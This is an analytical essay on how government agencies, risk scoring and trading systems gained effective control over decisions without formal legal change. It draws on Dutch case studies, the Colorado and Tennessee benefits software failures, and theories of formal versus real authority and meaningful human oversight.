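# How institutions handed authority to technical systems without a visible turning point: computerised administration, risk scores and automated trading

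## What it means for authority to move without a turning point

From the 1960s onward, government offices, parole boards, lenders and stock exchanges brought computers and statistical scores into work that officials, loan officers and traders had done by judgment. Most of these tools began as aids that stored files, printed letters, sorted applicants or transmitted trading orders. Over the following decades, many came to determine the outcome of routine cases, while the laws and job titles around them stayed the same or changed only afterwards.

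The main cases come from three fields. In public administration, agencies that pay benefits, assess taxes and collect fines bought their first computers in the 1960s and 1970s to keep records. By the 1990s, some agencies used computers to handle routine cases from application to decision letter without a caseworker. The Dutch student grants office made this whole transition.

Risk scoring took hold over roughly the same period. An actuarial risk score is a number that places a person in a group with a known past rate of some outcome, such as reoffending or failing to repay a loan. The US federal parole board began using one in the early 1970s, and credit scores spread through consumer lending between the 1970s and the 1990s.

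In securities trading, people on exchange floors or by telephone matched most buyers with sellers until the 1970s. Electronic exchanges replaced most of these people between the 1980s and the 2000s, and by the end of that period programs sent a large share of orders, faster than any trader could follow.

### Deciding and determining

Suppose a town's by-law gives a clerk the power to decide who gets a parking permit. At first she reads each application, looks up the street and types a letter with her decision. Then the town buys a computer that prints her letters. Some years later, a new program compares each address with a list of eligible streets and prints an approval or a refusal before she has seen the application. She now receives two hundred letters each morning and signs nearly all of them without opening the file, though the by-law has not changed.

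The clerk still has *formal authority*, the right conferred by law or office to make a decision and answer for it. But she has lost most of her *effective control*, the practical power to determine what the decision will be. Whoever drew up the list of streets and whoever programmed the system to refuse applications with a missing document fixed the result for thousands of applicants at once. Saying that authority moved to a technical system is shorthand for this kind of arrangement and does not imply that the computer has a will.

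*Discretion* is a decision-maker's freedom to choose between outcomes within the rules. The clerk used it when she gave a permit to a night nurse who lived on the edge of the zone. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) gives examples from welfare offices, where officials must judge whether an applicant is employable, or whether a student's parents are unwilling to pay. The *default* is the outcome that takes effect unless someone acts to change it, in this case the printed letter. An *override* is a person's decision to depart from what the system proposes. The clerk can override whenever she likes, but signing takes a few seconds, while an override means finding the file and perhaps explaining herself to a supervisor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes among its remedies a rule that reviewers document their reasons for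 agreeing as well as for disagreeing, which would remove much of that difference in effort.

Her signature has become a *nominal review*, a human sign-off that the rules require but that rarely changes the outcome. Data protection law distinguishes this from meaningful oversight. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, published by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), requires oversight to be more than a "token gesture" and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The clerk has the authority, but it is doubtful that she meets the rest of the test. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements that help to show why. An effective overseer needs causal power, epistemic access (enough understanding of the case and the system), self-control and fitting intentions. Having two hundred letters to review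 weakens all of these except the clerk's causal power.

### Why the office can stay the same

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) described authority in a way that helps to explain why it can move without anyone outside the town hall noticing. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined legal authority as resting on a belief that the rules are lawful and that those who hold office under them have the right to give orders. He contrasted it with traditional authority, where people are loyal to a chief whom custom has put in place, and charismatic authority, where they trust in one exceptional person. Under legal authority people owe obedience to an impersonal order, and to an official only within the scope of the office.

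A refusal letter binds the applicant because the competent office issued it, whether or not the officer thought about the case. A permit office can therefore change its whole way of reaching decisions without changing anyone's obligations, whereas a prophet's disciples would notice if someone replaced the prophet. *Bureaucracy* (Weber, 1921) also describes the modern office as relying on written files and on general rules that a newcomer can learn. Weber had clerks in mind, but a programmer also needs files and general rules.

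The gap between formal authority and effective control is much older than the computer. Weber argued that bureaucratic administration is control through knowledge, so the trained permanent official tends in the long run to get his way over the Cabinet minister, whom Weber called his "nominal superior".

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) later modelled this gap in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They separate the right to decide from "real authority", their term for effective control. A principal holds the right to decide, and a subordinate proposes a project. Let *E* be the probability that the principal finds out what each project is worth, and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. An informed principal picks the project she prefers. An uninformed one accepts the proposal, because a project chosen without information could be far worse. The subordinate therefore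 has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If *e* is 0.9 and *E* falls from 0.8 to 0.1, that probability rises from 0.18 to 0.81 while the principal's legal powers stay the same.

The model also gives a reason why *E* should fall. The principal's expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *B* is what her favourite project would bring her, *α* (between 0 and 1) is the fraction of *B* that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of informing herself. Differentiating with respect to *E* shows that a little more checking is worth *B*(1 − *eα*) to her, before its cost. With a mediocre subordinate, say *e* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.6, that comes to 0.7*B*. With an excellent one, *e* = 0.99 and *α* = 0.95, it is about 0.06*B*. The better the proposals, the less it pays to look at them, and a perfectly conscientious superior will look less.

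Aghion and Tirole wrote about human subordinates, who have careers and private interests. Programs have neither, so the good deal of their analysis that concerns keeping subordinates motivated does not apply, but the part about information does. They list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority downward, and these fit a benefits office with a million files and a market where prices move in milliseconds.

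### What would count as a turning point

"No visible turning point" could describe any change unless it is defined so that evidence can contradict it. A change in who decides has a visible turning point if the named decision-maker changed on a public date, such as that of a statute, a regulation or a published reorganisation, and who or what determined outcomes changed at the same time. If there is no such date, the shift had no visible turning point.

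Testing this requires a legal record of whom the rules named as the decision-maker each year and a practical record of whose choices determined the results. The two may differ because the rules never changed, as with the parking clerk, because a legislature took years to write down what an office was already doing, or because a law permitted automation long before anyone used it. The day a program went live does not count as a turning point by itself, even if the technicians remember it well, because the public record shows no change of decision-maker on that day.

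Authority sometimes moves at a visible turning point, and Bovens and Zouridis document one such case in detail. Until 1990, several people had discretion over what happened to a Dutch driver caught speeding. A police officer could let him off with a warning. If he got a ticket and did not pay, a public prosecutor looked at the circumstances and could lower the sum or drop the case, and after that a judge could impose a sanction. In 1990 law and practice changed together. The Netherlands moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced a large information system. A new central agency received the data, increasingly from roadside cameras, and its computers issued fines without human intervention. A person looked at a case only if the driver appealed, which few did. Bovens and Zouridis judge that the old process stayed largely intact until the end of the 1980s and then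 changed "in a single stroke", although the police and prosecutors had kept computerised records since the late 1970s and individual assessment had already weakened in places.

The same two authors describe the student grants office, where a 1986 statute confirmed a change that officers had worked under since the start of the decade. The *recognition lag* is the time between a system taking effective control and an official finding or law acknowledging it. In that office, it lasted several years.

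The definition requires more than slowness. If the practical record drifts over fifteen years, no single day can match it, so there is some force in the objection that every slow change lacks a date and the definition finds what it was built to find. But a slow change can still leave public marks, for example if a legislature votes on each stage or renames the decision-maker when the balance tips. In the two Dutch cases, politicians approved the budgets and the amended regulations, but according to Bovens and Zouridis there was never an explicit debate on whether the transformation was desirable. Theories of gradual institutional change offer reasons to expect this to be common.

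The same pattern can occur without machines. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how emperors in Tang China began sending orders through palace eunuchs to reach their generals quickly. The eunuchs started as messengers, then gained the power to put some reports ahead of others, and in time decided which problems the emperor treated as urgent, while he kept all his formal powers. Niu offers the episode as a template for what AI systems that filter and draft documents might do to the officials who sign them. The episode is weak evidence about modern offices, but it illustrates how control over the order of the paperwork can turn into control over the result.

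### Four signs of a shift

If control can shift without a change in the legal record, evidence of the shift has to come from somewhere else. Four signs can be measured, but each misses something.

One measure is the share of cases that the system settles with no person involved. Sweden has unusually broad figures from a survey by its national audit office (Swedish NAO, 2020), in which 13 agencies reported 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019. Software made 121 million of them, or 82 per cent, from start to finish, and fully automated decisions went back to the 1970s. A further 16 million passed through partly automated processes, but the count cannot show whether the official involved weighed anything. The parking clerk's town would report a share of zero, because a person is involved in every case. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person outside the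 chain of decisions who can really monitor it and step in may give better oversight than one inside it who rubber-stamps. A high share can also mislead, because automating a rule that never left the clerk a choice moves very little discretion.

The *override rate* is the share of cases in which a person departs from what the system proposes. A rate near zero may often reflect nominal review, but it does not prove it. In a simple version of Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior overrides a proposal when she is informed and disagrees with it. This happens with probability *E*(1 − *α*), where *E* is the chance that she is informed and *α* is the chance that she and her subordinate prefer the same option. An override rate of 2 per cent could therefore come from an office whose officials studied every file and agreed with the system 98 times in 100, or from one whose officials studied one file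 in 25 and disagreed with the system on half of those.

Telling the two offices apart requires examining the cases in which officials agreed with the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes auditing a sample of these cases and having reviewers form a judgment before they see the recommendation. High override rates are no easier to interpret. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that frequent correction does not amount to good oversight, and recommends that reviewers study individual cases alongside the figures. Officials can overrule a sound proposal for a bad reason. They can also get the result they want by changing the data they enter, in which case the log shows no override.

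Another sign that authority has moved is a change in who must prove an error. When the clerk decided, she had to find a ground for refusing before she refused. Now the refusal comes first, and the applicant has to show that the list of streets is wrong, probably without having seen it. This can happen with no change in the legal burden of proof, because the system acts and a person looks only if someone complains. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* explains that the number of complaints is a poor measure of this change, since people may stay silent because they do not know the procedure or are afraid of the consequences. It recommends that agencies track how long objections take and how many succeed, and check whether someone other than the first decision-maker re-examines the case. Even then, the sign means little without a baseline, because applicants often had to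 prove things to human officials too, and some of those officials regarded what they handed out as a favour.

The last sign is whether the institution could still decide without the system. If the permit program failed for a month, the town hall would need people who know the rules well enough to apply them, and a description of what the program had been doing, to keep issuing permits. Both can disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. At the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, Bovens and Zouridis found staff who entered data, checked addresses and handled stray payments, but no longer made any legal assessments. The Swedish auditors found that agencies lacked clear and readable documentation of their automated processes.

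This sign is the hardest to measure, because agencies seldom switch a system off to see what happens, and a short breakdown shows only whether the work can wait. It also includes dependence on things that have no authority over decisions. A town hall cannot issue permits for long without electricity, but the power company has no say in who gets one. Weber thought that modern societies could no longer function without their trained officials, but he treated who controlled those officials as a separate question. An institution that cannot do without its software may still have people who understand it and change it when they disagree with the results.

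## How office computers went from keeping records to deciding cases

Until the mid-1960s, officials at the Dutch Ministry of Education awarded student grants by hand, and most of them knew the students who applied. By the late 1980s, a computer decided the applications, and an official looked at an application only if the student objected.

### Officials who knew their applicants

The grants officers were street-level bureaucrats, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over the benefits or penalties they hand out. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Lipsky argued that such people make policy as well as carry it out. Written rules never fit every case, and the office never has time to examine each one fully, so its workers develop routines for coping, and in practice those routines are the policy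 the public experiences.

Bovens and Zouridis describe the early grants office as a place of this kind. An officer had to judge whether a student was gifted enough for a scholarship and poor enough to need one, which could mean estimating the income of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts. Mostly the same students applied every year, and officers sometimes telephoned them to ask how they were getting on, or asked a dean about their progress. Officers could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. The main check on the officers was that a superior had to sign their decisions.

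### How one automated step led to the next

The office's first computers stored data about students and printed decisions that officers had already made. The printed decisions followed templates, so the office had to sort its decisions into categories. With these categories, officers could assess more and more cases by a standard method. The method fixed which facts mattered, so the office could then standardise how it collected them.

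Suppose an officer wanted to reduce a student's grant slightly because the student lived with an aunt who fed him. In a typed letter, the officer could explain this in a sentence. With templates, he needed a category for it, and if only five students a year were in this situation, it was easier to ignore it.

Offices standardised their work from the end of the process, the letter, back towards the beginning, the application. According to Bovens and Zouridis, automating one step forces an organisation to standardise the steps that come before it. Those steps are then easy to automate too. Each move is a modest improvement to a system the office already has, but going back would mean undoing every later step that relies on it.

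The office also faced a growing number of applicants, because the government was widening the grants scheme. It might have standardised its work even if it had only had typewriters. Bovens and Zouridis name both computers and the wider scheme as causes, but the history of a single agency is not enough to separate their effects.

By the early 1980s the officers did little more than accept or reject the decisions that the computer proposed. They were still formally responsible for assessing each application, but Bovens and Zouridis write that in practice they "merely pressed a button". The review seems to have been nominal, though Bovens and Zouridis don't report how often officers rejected a proposal.

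The Student Finance Act of 1986 confirmed the change and set out the assessment in great detail. A directorate of the ministry became an independent agency, the Informatiseringsbank, where form processors replaced the grants officers. They typed in the students' forms, and the computer produced and printed a decision without further input from them. A few grants officers stayed on to handle objections and appeals.

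About ten years later, students were complaining in large numbers, and employees disliked what had become conveyor-belt work. Different schemes ran on different computers, so the same person could appear in several systems. The agency responded by renaming itself the Informatiebeheergroep, redesigning its systems and automating more of the work. Students increasingly entered their own data by floppy disk, modem or the internet, which made the form processors unnecessary too. The agency also began building a single computer system for all its schemes, linked to the tax authorities' income data and the municipalities' personal data.

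### Why traffic fines changed at once

In Dutch traffic enforcement, computerised records had much less effect, and the old process largely held until the reform of 1990. This was probably because traffic offences fell under criminal law, which required that an independent judge be able to assess each case individually. The ministry could change how it granted scholarships without asking anyone, since a scholarship was close to a favour. Police and prosecutors could computerise their files, but they could not hand the assessment to a computer until the legislature had moved the offences into administrative law.

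The new law also left officials much less to assess. A driver who exceeded the limit by 15 kilometres an hour now owed a fixed sum whatever the circumstances. Under the old system, a prosecutor could lower the fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing. According to Bovens and Zouridis, the new law did not allow this, and the new collection agency had no means of doing it. At first the agency did not print its telephone number on the penalty notices, because it did not expect to talk to the people it fined.

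### Three types of agency

Bovens and Zouridis derived three types of public agency from these two cases. The types differ in what the computer does and in who remains at the centre of the organisation.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done by computer | Recording data | Assessing cases and moving them along | Carrying out and controlling the whole process |
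| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Core staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Legal rules | Open, with ample discretion | Detailed, with little discretion | Detailed, with no discretion in carrying them out |

In a *system-level agency*, software decides the routine cases, and the people who design it hold the discretion that caseworkers once had. The remaining staff build and maintain the systems, manage production, or deal with the public through help desks and complaints departments.

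The middle type, which Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy, covers two rather different situations. A grants officer in 1982 could still reject what the computer proposed, while a form processor in 1987 could only type. By their own account, then, caseworkers had lost control of routine grants before the agency reached the third type, the system-level bureaucracy. Later changes affected who entered the data and how one agency's computers exchanged it with another's. The third type was also partly a forecast, since in 2002 the grants agency was still developing its new system and Bovens and Zouridis described both agencies as gradually turning into system-level bureaucracies.

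They did not expect every public body to follow. Their argument concerns "decision-making factories", agencies that apply a legal framework to thousands of similar cases, and they left open whether it would extend to teaching, nursing or policing. Even among these agencies, they thought some conditions favoured the change, including law with an if/then structure. A programmer can copy a table of speeding fines into software almost line by line, but cannot do the same with a statute that requires an official to weigh interests, such as a neighbour's daylight against an owner's wish to build.

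Large volumes and central management help too, because a single organisation with hundreds of people doing the same task can save a great deal by automating it, whereas many small independent offices feel less pressure to do so. Bovens and Zouridis thought an agency also needed a dominant coalition of legal experts and system designers, backed by managers who wanted efficiency. Once the first systems are running, they add to the pressure for central management and more detailed law, which make further systems easier to introduce. This feedback makes it hard to tell in advance which agencies will stay as they are.

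### Whether the law was better applied

Bovens and Zouridis called the system-level agency "the zenith of legal rational authority", referring to the kind of authority that Weber thought rested on impersonal rules. An official can look out of the window and see that an applicant came by car, but a program uses only the data it is given, so it treats two students with the same data alike. In principle, the decisions that people receive can match the legislature's rules completely.

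In *Automated Discretion* (2020), a follow-up to the 2002 article, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens point out that Dutch officials in many policy areas had almost no detailed rules to follow in the early years of computing. There was also no independent judge for administrative affairs until the end of the 1980s. Informal customs, such as the rule about sewing, were the main limit on what an official could do.

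Bovens and Zouridis cite a 2000 study by Groothuis and Svensson, which found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when an expert system (a program that applies coded rules to the facts of a case) supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred when the system covered only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily. This is an early example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it against other evidence. In a footnote, Bovens and Zouridis conclude that the screen-level agency, where officials decide cases with a computer's help, may be only the third-best option for the constitutional state. If they are right, an agency that automates gradually may pass through its least reliable stage, and one that stops halfway to keep people involved may remain in that stage.

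They worried mainly that full automation would be too rigid. A rule applied without regard to circumstances can also be arbitrary, because it treats people the same even when they differ in ways that matter. They proposed hardship clauses, which let an agency depart from a rule when the outcome is plainly unjust, and a charter guaranteeing citizens an individual assessment by a member of staff on request. Both would restore some of the discretion that the ratchet had removed.

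### What the follow-up found

Zouridis and colleagues later discussed two more Dutch cases, which van Eck had studied in 2015 and 2016. One was child benefit, which is paid to nearly all parents and is separate from the childcare benefit later at the centre of a national scandal. When parents register a birth, the municipality sends the data to the Social Insurance Bank, which automatically prepares an application and asks the parents to check it. In 2014 the computer made 77 per cent of the decisions that followed. Civil servants handled the rest, either because the system had flagged a possible fraud risk or because the family had ties abroad and the database lacked the necessary information. The amount changes when the child turns 6 and again at 12, but parents receive a decision about the change only if they ask for one.

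The other case was income tax. Employers' software calculates and withholds tax on wages, the tax administration fills in most of each return from the data it receives, and the citizen checks and signs it. The computer decided about 90 per cent of roughly 11 million returns a year. The resulting income figure then goes into a national database that other agencies use to calculate means-tested payments.

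These chains extend the ratchet beyond a single office. One agency's output is another's input, so legislators harmonise definitions to make the data fit. Agencies also reuse data whose definitions only roughly match their own. Errors spread with the data and are hard to undo. The law often allows an official to correct a decision retroactively, but in the systems van Eck studied, staff could not delete a decision once the computer had stored it as a code. They could only add a note that it was wrong.

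None of this required advanced technology. The programs calculated results by putting data into formulas, and Zouridis and colleagues liken them to a Norwegian housing aid system that the legal scholar Jon Bing said nobody would call artificial intelligence. The programs were also old, and programmers had added to them for so many years that even the agencies' IT experts could no longer separate the decision rules from the rest of the process.

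The figures largely support the 2002 forecast, though 77 and 90 per cent fall short of full automation, and the original table lists human involvement as "none". Dutch agencies also abandoned several major revisions of their systems at great cost, and parliament held an inquiry into the failures.

### Offices where people still decide

Other researchers have found that front-line staff keep more discretion than the three types suggest. Zouridis and colleagues cite Jorna and Wagenaar, who concluded in 2007 from two Dutch cases that computers had hidden officials' discretion without moving it elsewhere. Officials still interpreted rules, but managers and lawyers now saw their work through reports and management data and talked to them less. Paraciani and Rizza (2025) describe front-line workers who got more information from a digital tool but only partly used it, preferring their traditional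 relationship with clients.

In *Automation and discretion* (2021), de Boer and Raaphorst tried to measure the effect by surveying inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority in 2018, when it was introducing a system called INSPECT. Inspectors entered their observations, the system generated a verdict on whether a business complied, and inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it. Of the 549 inspectors in the final sample, 82 used INSPECT. They reported slightly less freedom and a somewhat stricter attachment to rules than their colleagues. But the difference in perceived freedom was statistically significant only at the 10% level (*p* = 0.069), and it did not explain the stricter attachment to rules.

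De Boer and Raaphorst report that automation reduced perceived discretion, yet they also state that they found no evidence that it curtailed discretion. Their data cannot really settle the matter because they rest on a single question about whether the authority's enforcement policy felt like a harness. How free inspectors feel may not match how often they accept the system's verdicts or work around them. The minister responsible stopped INSPECT in 2019 because of its cost and poor project management, so nobody could observe its effects over ten years.

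Reviews of the wider research disagree. Busch and Henriksen (2018), in *Digital Discretion*, reviewed 44 articles and concluded that street-level bureaucracy was shrinking as more officials operated computers instead of meeting clients. Luo (2024), in the master's thesis *Street-Level Bureaucratic Responses to Government Technology*, concluded instead that the transition to system-level agencies remains "largely theoretical, with limited empirical support". Luo acknowledges that large executive agencies can make the change more easily than organisations that depend on human judgment.

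The type of work probably accounts for much of the disagreement. In *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, Putri and Syahrina compared 21 empirical studies published between 2020 and 2025. Officials lost most discretion in highly standardised fields such as employment services and kept most of it in policing. That fits the conditions Bovens and Zouridis proposed, although the finding about policing comes from a single study. The public administration scholar Peter Hupe notes that teachers, nurses and environmental inspectors still meet the people they deal with face to face.

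*Research on digital discretion* (Johansson, 2025) reviewed 168 articles on how technology affects the autonomy of street-level officials. Studies of this kind need officials to interview, so they tend to miss agencies that no longer have caseworkers. Those agencies are more likely to appear in administrative statistics such as the Swedish auditors' survey. The thin evidence of complete transitions in this literature is therefore a weaker sign that they are rare than it would otherwise be.

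An official can handle a case without controlling the whole process. Dutch tax inspectors still use their judgment on the returns of small and medium-sized businesses, but Zouridis and colleagues report that an algorithm chooses which of those returns an inspector sees and which the computer settles alone. Ministers and senior managers still keep their formal authority, and they must approve a new program or a new link between two agencies before anyone can use it.

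## Who holds discretion once rules are written as software

A minister who approves a new benefits system usually sees its budget, its timetable and a summary of its purpose. But the system contains thousands of smaller choices about how to apply the law, and the people who write it have to make them, often without noticing.

### What a statute leaves open

US food stamp law counts people as homeless if they sleep in someone else's home as a "temporary accommodation for not more than 90 days". Homeless recipients can deduct more from their income, which may raise their benefit. Suppose a woman loses her flat and moves in with her sister, who agrees to let her stay for 150 days. She applies for food stamps on day 30.

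One program subtracts the date she moved in from today's date, gets 30 days, and classes her as homeless. Another uses the planned length of the stay, gets 150 days, and does not class her as homeless. Both readings are defensible, because "not more than 90 days" could describe the time she has spent there or the arrangement she has made. The programs agree from day 91, but for the two months before that she may receive more under the first. A regulation or a staff manual might settle the point, but if neither does, the program must still apply one of the two readings.

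The second program must also handle applicants who don't know how long they will stay. The programmer can treat a blank field as zero days or as a failed test, or block the application until someone enters a number. A caseworker could have left the question open and telephoned in a month. The order of the tests matters too. If a benefit has an income limit and a deduction for homeless people, a program that applies the limit before the deduction will turn away some applicants who would otherwise have qualified.

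In *Technological Due Process*, the legal scholar Citron (2008) describes several ways in which coding choices drift from the law. Programmers often know little about the policy and may prefer questions with a yes or no answer. Food stamp law limits unemployed adults without children to three months of benefits, subject to six exceptions that refer to further exceptions, and a programmer may be tempted to code the limit and leave out the exceptions. The design of a form can have the same effect. In 2005 Florida's online application had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such claims. Caseworkers could not override the omission because people could apply only through that form.

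Caseworkers also misread rules, but their mistakes vary from one caseworker to another. A program applies the same interpretation, right or wrong, to every applicant.

### Colorado's wrong rules

In September 2004, after a twenty-day trial in a few counties, Colorado launched the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS), which determined eligibility for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and cash welfare across the state. According to Citron, programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into it between September 2004 and April 2007.

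One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits found in neither federal nor state law. Others denied benefits to pregnant women and cut off food stamps to people with past drug problems. Some mistakes favoured applicants, such as a rule that gave food stamps to college students who worked too few hours to qualify. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. The food stamp error rate was 7.4 per cent in 2005, compared with about 2.9 per cent before the launch and 5.5 per cent nationally, though the wrong rules may not explain the whole increase.

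The figure of 900 comes from the system's release notes, which list corrections, so it leaves out errors that nobody had found. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes the 900 as rules that had never gone through public rule-making. That is a weaker claim, since a coded rule can skip the procedure and still match the law. In a separate review in 2005, the consulting firm Deloitte counted 175 distinct defects in the Medicaid table alone, which makes a total in the hundreds believable.

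Caseworkers reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions throughout this period. Many clearly noticed errors, although Citron attributes the caseworkers' failure to stop them largely to automation bias. They typed in false data to make the program produce the right result, and officials issued 5,943 pages of instructions for working around its faults. These workarounds gave caseworkers some control, but only over errors they recognised.

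### Why rule-making procedures missed them

American administrative law has separate safeguards for general rules and for individual decisions. An agency that makes a general rule must usually publish it, invite comments and respond to them. Someone who loses a benefit is entitled to notice of the reasons and a hearing. Citron argues that CBMS, Colorado's benefits software, made general rules and decided individual cases at the same time, and escaped both sets of safeguards.

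The coded rules never went through the public procedure used for the official ones, because nobody at the agency thought of programming as rule-making. Colorado did not publish the code, so outsiders could not compare it with the law. Trade secrecy was a poor excuse, since the state's own programmers had written the tables that held the rules. Texas officials rejected a request for the design of a similar system, saying that source code was not public information.

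Citron argues that a programming mistake can count as a new rule, even though it may seem no different from a typing error, because courts look at what an agency does. A federal appeals court once held that an agency had adopted a rule by following a supposedly non-binding policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases. By that standard, a mistake applied to every applicant for two years looks like a rule. Her argument is persuasive about who should have been consulted, but it does not show that the programmers had discretion, because they determined the outcome for cancer patients without choosing it.

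Hearings were a poor way to find such errors. Citron gives the example of a sixty-year-old woman who stayed with her sister for two weeks and now lives on the street, but whom CBMS does not classify as homeless. Her caseworker may have entered the facts wrongly, or the program may exclude anyone who has stayed with relatives. The result may also depend on the caseworker's answer to whether she was a "beggar", a question in the program that no law required. CBMS kept no record of the steps behind a decision, so neither she nor the hearing officer could find out which explanation was correct.

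A person challenging an automated decision could ask for an expert to read the code, but courts decide how much procedure she is owed by weighing its cost against its likely benefit. If the expert costs $20,000 and she stands to lose $2,000 a year, the request looks extravagant. But if the same line of code affects 5,000 other people, correcting it is worth $10 million a year to them, and applying the correction to all of their cases costs almost nothing extra. Citron argues that a court looking at one case counts the expert's full cost but only a small part of the benefit.

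### Who can have a rule changed

Colorado eventually found many of its errors, partly because the failure was so large that it led to lawsuits and audits. Correcting them was slow. Newspapers reported the rule about cancer patients in 2005, but programmers did not fix it until 2007.

By then, state programmers were already writing and maintaining the tables of rules, while a private contractor, EDS, built and ran the software that applied them. Outsourcing therefore cannot explain why the original rules were wrong. It mattered more later, when contractors also controlled much of the work of changing the rules.

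Deloitte has maintained and updated CBMS since 2018. Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* puts the cost at $30 million to $50 million a year. The Center campaigns for benefit recipients, but it cites contract documents and state presentations. The state must pay for a minimum number of hours whether or not it needs them, and the contract has no method for checking Deloitte's estimates of how long a change will take. In 2024 the backlog was 57 projects, which Deloitte estimated would take 175,500 to 250,000 hours over two years. A county worker found an error that kept a woman off benefits during a high-risk pregnancy, and correcting it took at least two months.

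In such an arrangement the agency keeps the right to order a change, while the contractor estimates its price and delivery date. These estimates help to determine which errors are corrected, even though the contractor has no authority over the content of the rule, because an agency that can afford only ten changes this year will tolerate any remaining errors.

Federal regulations reinforce the split by requiring civil servants to decide benefit claims and agencies to outsource the technology, according to *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025). A civil servant protected from political pressure therefore makes the decision, but someone outside the civil service may write the program that proposes it.

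Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) describes how Colorado tried to regain control. A 2025 federal law changed the eligibility rules for food stamps and Medicaid. Updating CBMS to match would cost about $60 million, and the state risked missing the deadlines if the contractor kept to its usual timetable. In December 2024 the state had hired its first head of product for the system, who reported directly to the heads of both departments responsible for it. She proposed hiring 14 technologists for $4.5 million instead of following a $10 million plan for 29 project managers, who would have written documents for the next contract.

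Independent assessments in 2025 found the code so entangled that even small changes were risky and expensive. Colorado decided to rebuild the system under its own direction, at an estimated cost of $140 million to $190 million over three to four years. This account relies on interviews and correspondence with senior state officials, who have reason to present the decision favourably, and the new system is still unproven. The case does show that an agency can take back the power to change its own rules, and the estimate gives an idea of how much going without that power can cost.

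### Tennessee's Medicaid system

In 2019 Tennessee's Medicaid agency, TennCare, launched an eligibility system that could approve or end coverage without human intervention. People who lost their coverage sued the agency's director, and the case produced sworn evidence about who made which choices. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the constitutional guarantee of due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The plaintiffs won, at least in part, on ten of fifteen issues.

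Several failures came from code and data. Michael Hill qualified for Medicaid in a category for people disabled since before age 22, which does not count their social security income. When TennCare moved his records to the new system, they ended up in a different category that counted some of this income, and the program decided his income was too high. TennCare restored him to the right category fifteen months later, after three appeals. DiJuana Davis's family shared a case number with another family in an old database, and the transfer merged the two families' records. TennCare's letters went to the wrong address, and when nobody answered, the system ended coverage for her and her five children. She could not have an operation that TennCare had already approved. The agency had no way to identify others in the same position and relied on them to appeal or reapply.

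The letters came from if-then rules. Each included a statement that TennCare had looked at "different kinds of coverage", whether or not the program had considered every category. The court found this misleading.

Other failures were deliberate. More than 179,000 people received letters that cited a 95-page compendium of regulations instead of the specific rule that disqualified them. Kimberly Hagan, the official in charge of eligibility, admitted that federal law required a specific citation. TennCare kept the general one for over three years after its rules were final because it prioritized other changes to the system. Deloitte had designed and built the software and still maintained it, but the court found that Hagan had the "ultimate say" over its design and made the final decisions on updates. Judge Waverly Crenshaw also wrote, as quoted in Tennessee Lookout's *Federal court*, that TennCare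 "sat on its hands for months" before fixing system-wide errors.

The ruling established liability but did not decide the remedy. The court clarified in an *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (September 2024) that its opinion was neither final nor appealable. The Tennessee Justice Center, which represented the plaintiffs, reports that the judge sent the parties to mediation, with a hearing on remedies to follow if mediation failed.

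### Whether designers gained the power

Bovens and Zouridis, who studied the Dutch grants office, concluded that system designers gain the discretion that caseworkers lose. *Computers and Politics* (1982), an earlier study of American cities by Danziger, Dutton, Kling and colleagues, seems to contradict this. It found that the people who gained influence when city governments adopted computers were mostly those who already had it.

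In 1976, the research team did fieldwork in 42 cities with more than 50,000 inhabitants. They interviewed officials and computing staff and surveyed employees who used computers. They then compared four accounts of who controlled computing: technical experts, managers pursuing the interests of the whole organisation, many groups bargaining among themselves, or whichever officials already dominated the government.

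The last account, reinforcement politics, fitted best. Computing specialists had considerable influence over technical matters, but decisions about what to computerise, and for whose benefit, tended to follow the interests of the dominant officials. Depending on the city, these might be a strong mayor, a professional city manager or the heads of large departments.

The fieldwork captured only one period, so findings about shifts in influence depended heavily on what people reported. City computers in the 1970s mostly handled work such as payroll, billing, police records and budget reports, and were seldom used to decide whether someone qualified for a benefit. The study also concentrated on influence within city government and largely left out caseworkers' power over applicants.

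The two accounts conflict if designers can get results that the people in charge do not want. Citron gives a possible example from Massachusetts, where technology specialists talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been hard and expensive to automate. Her source is the recollection of one person at a legal services organisation, and the officials may have just accepted a fair estimate of the cost. In Tennessee, Hagan had final authority over Deloitte. Colorado's leaders overcame their dependence on a contractor once they decided to, though this took them two decades. On large questions, these cases look more like reinforcement than rule by technicians.

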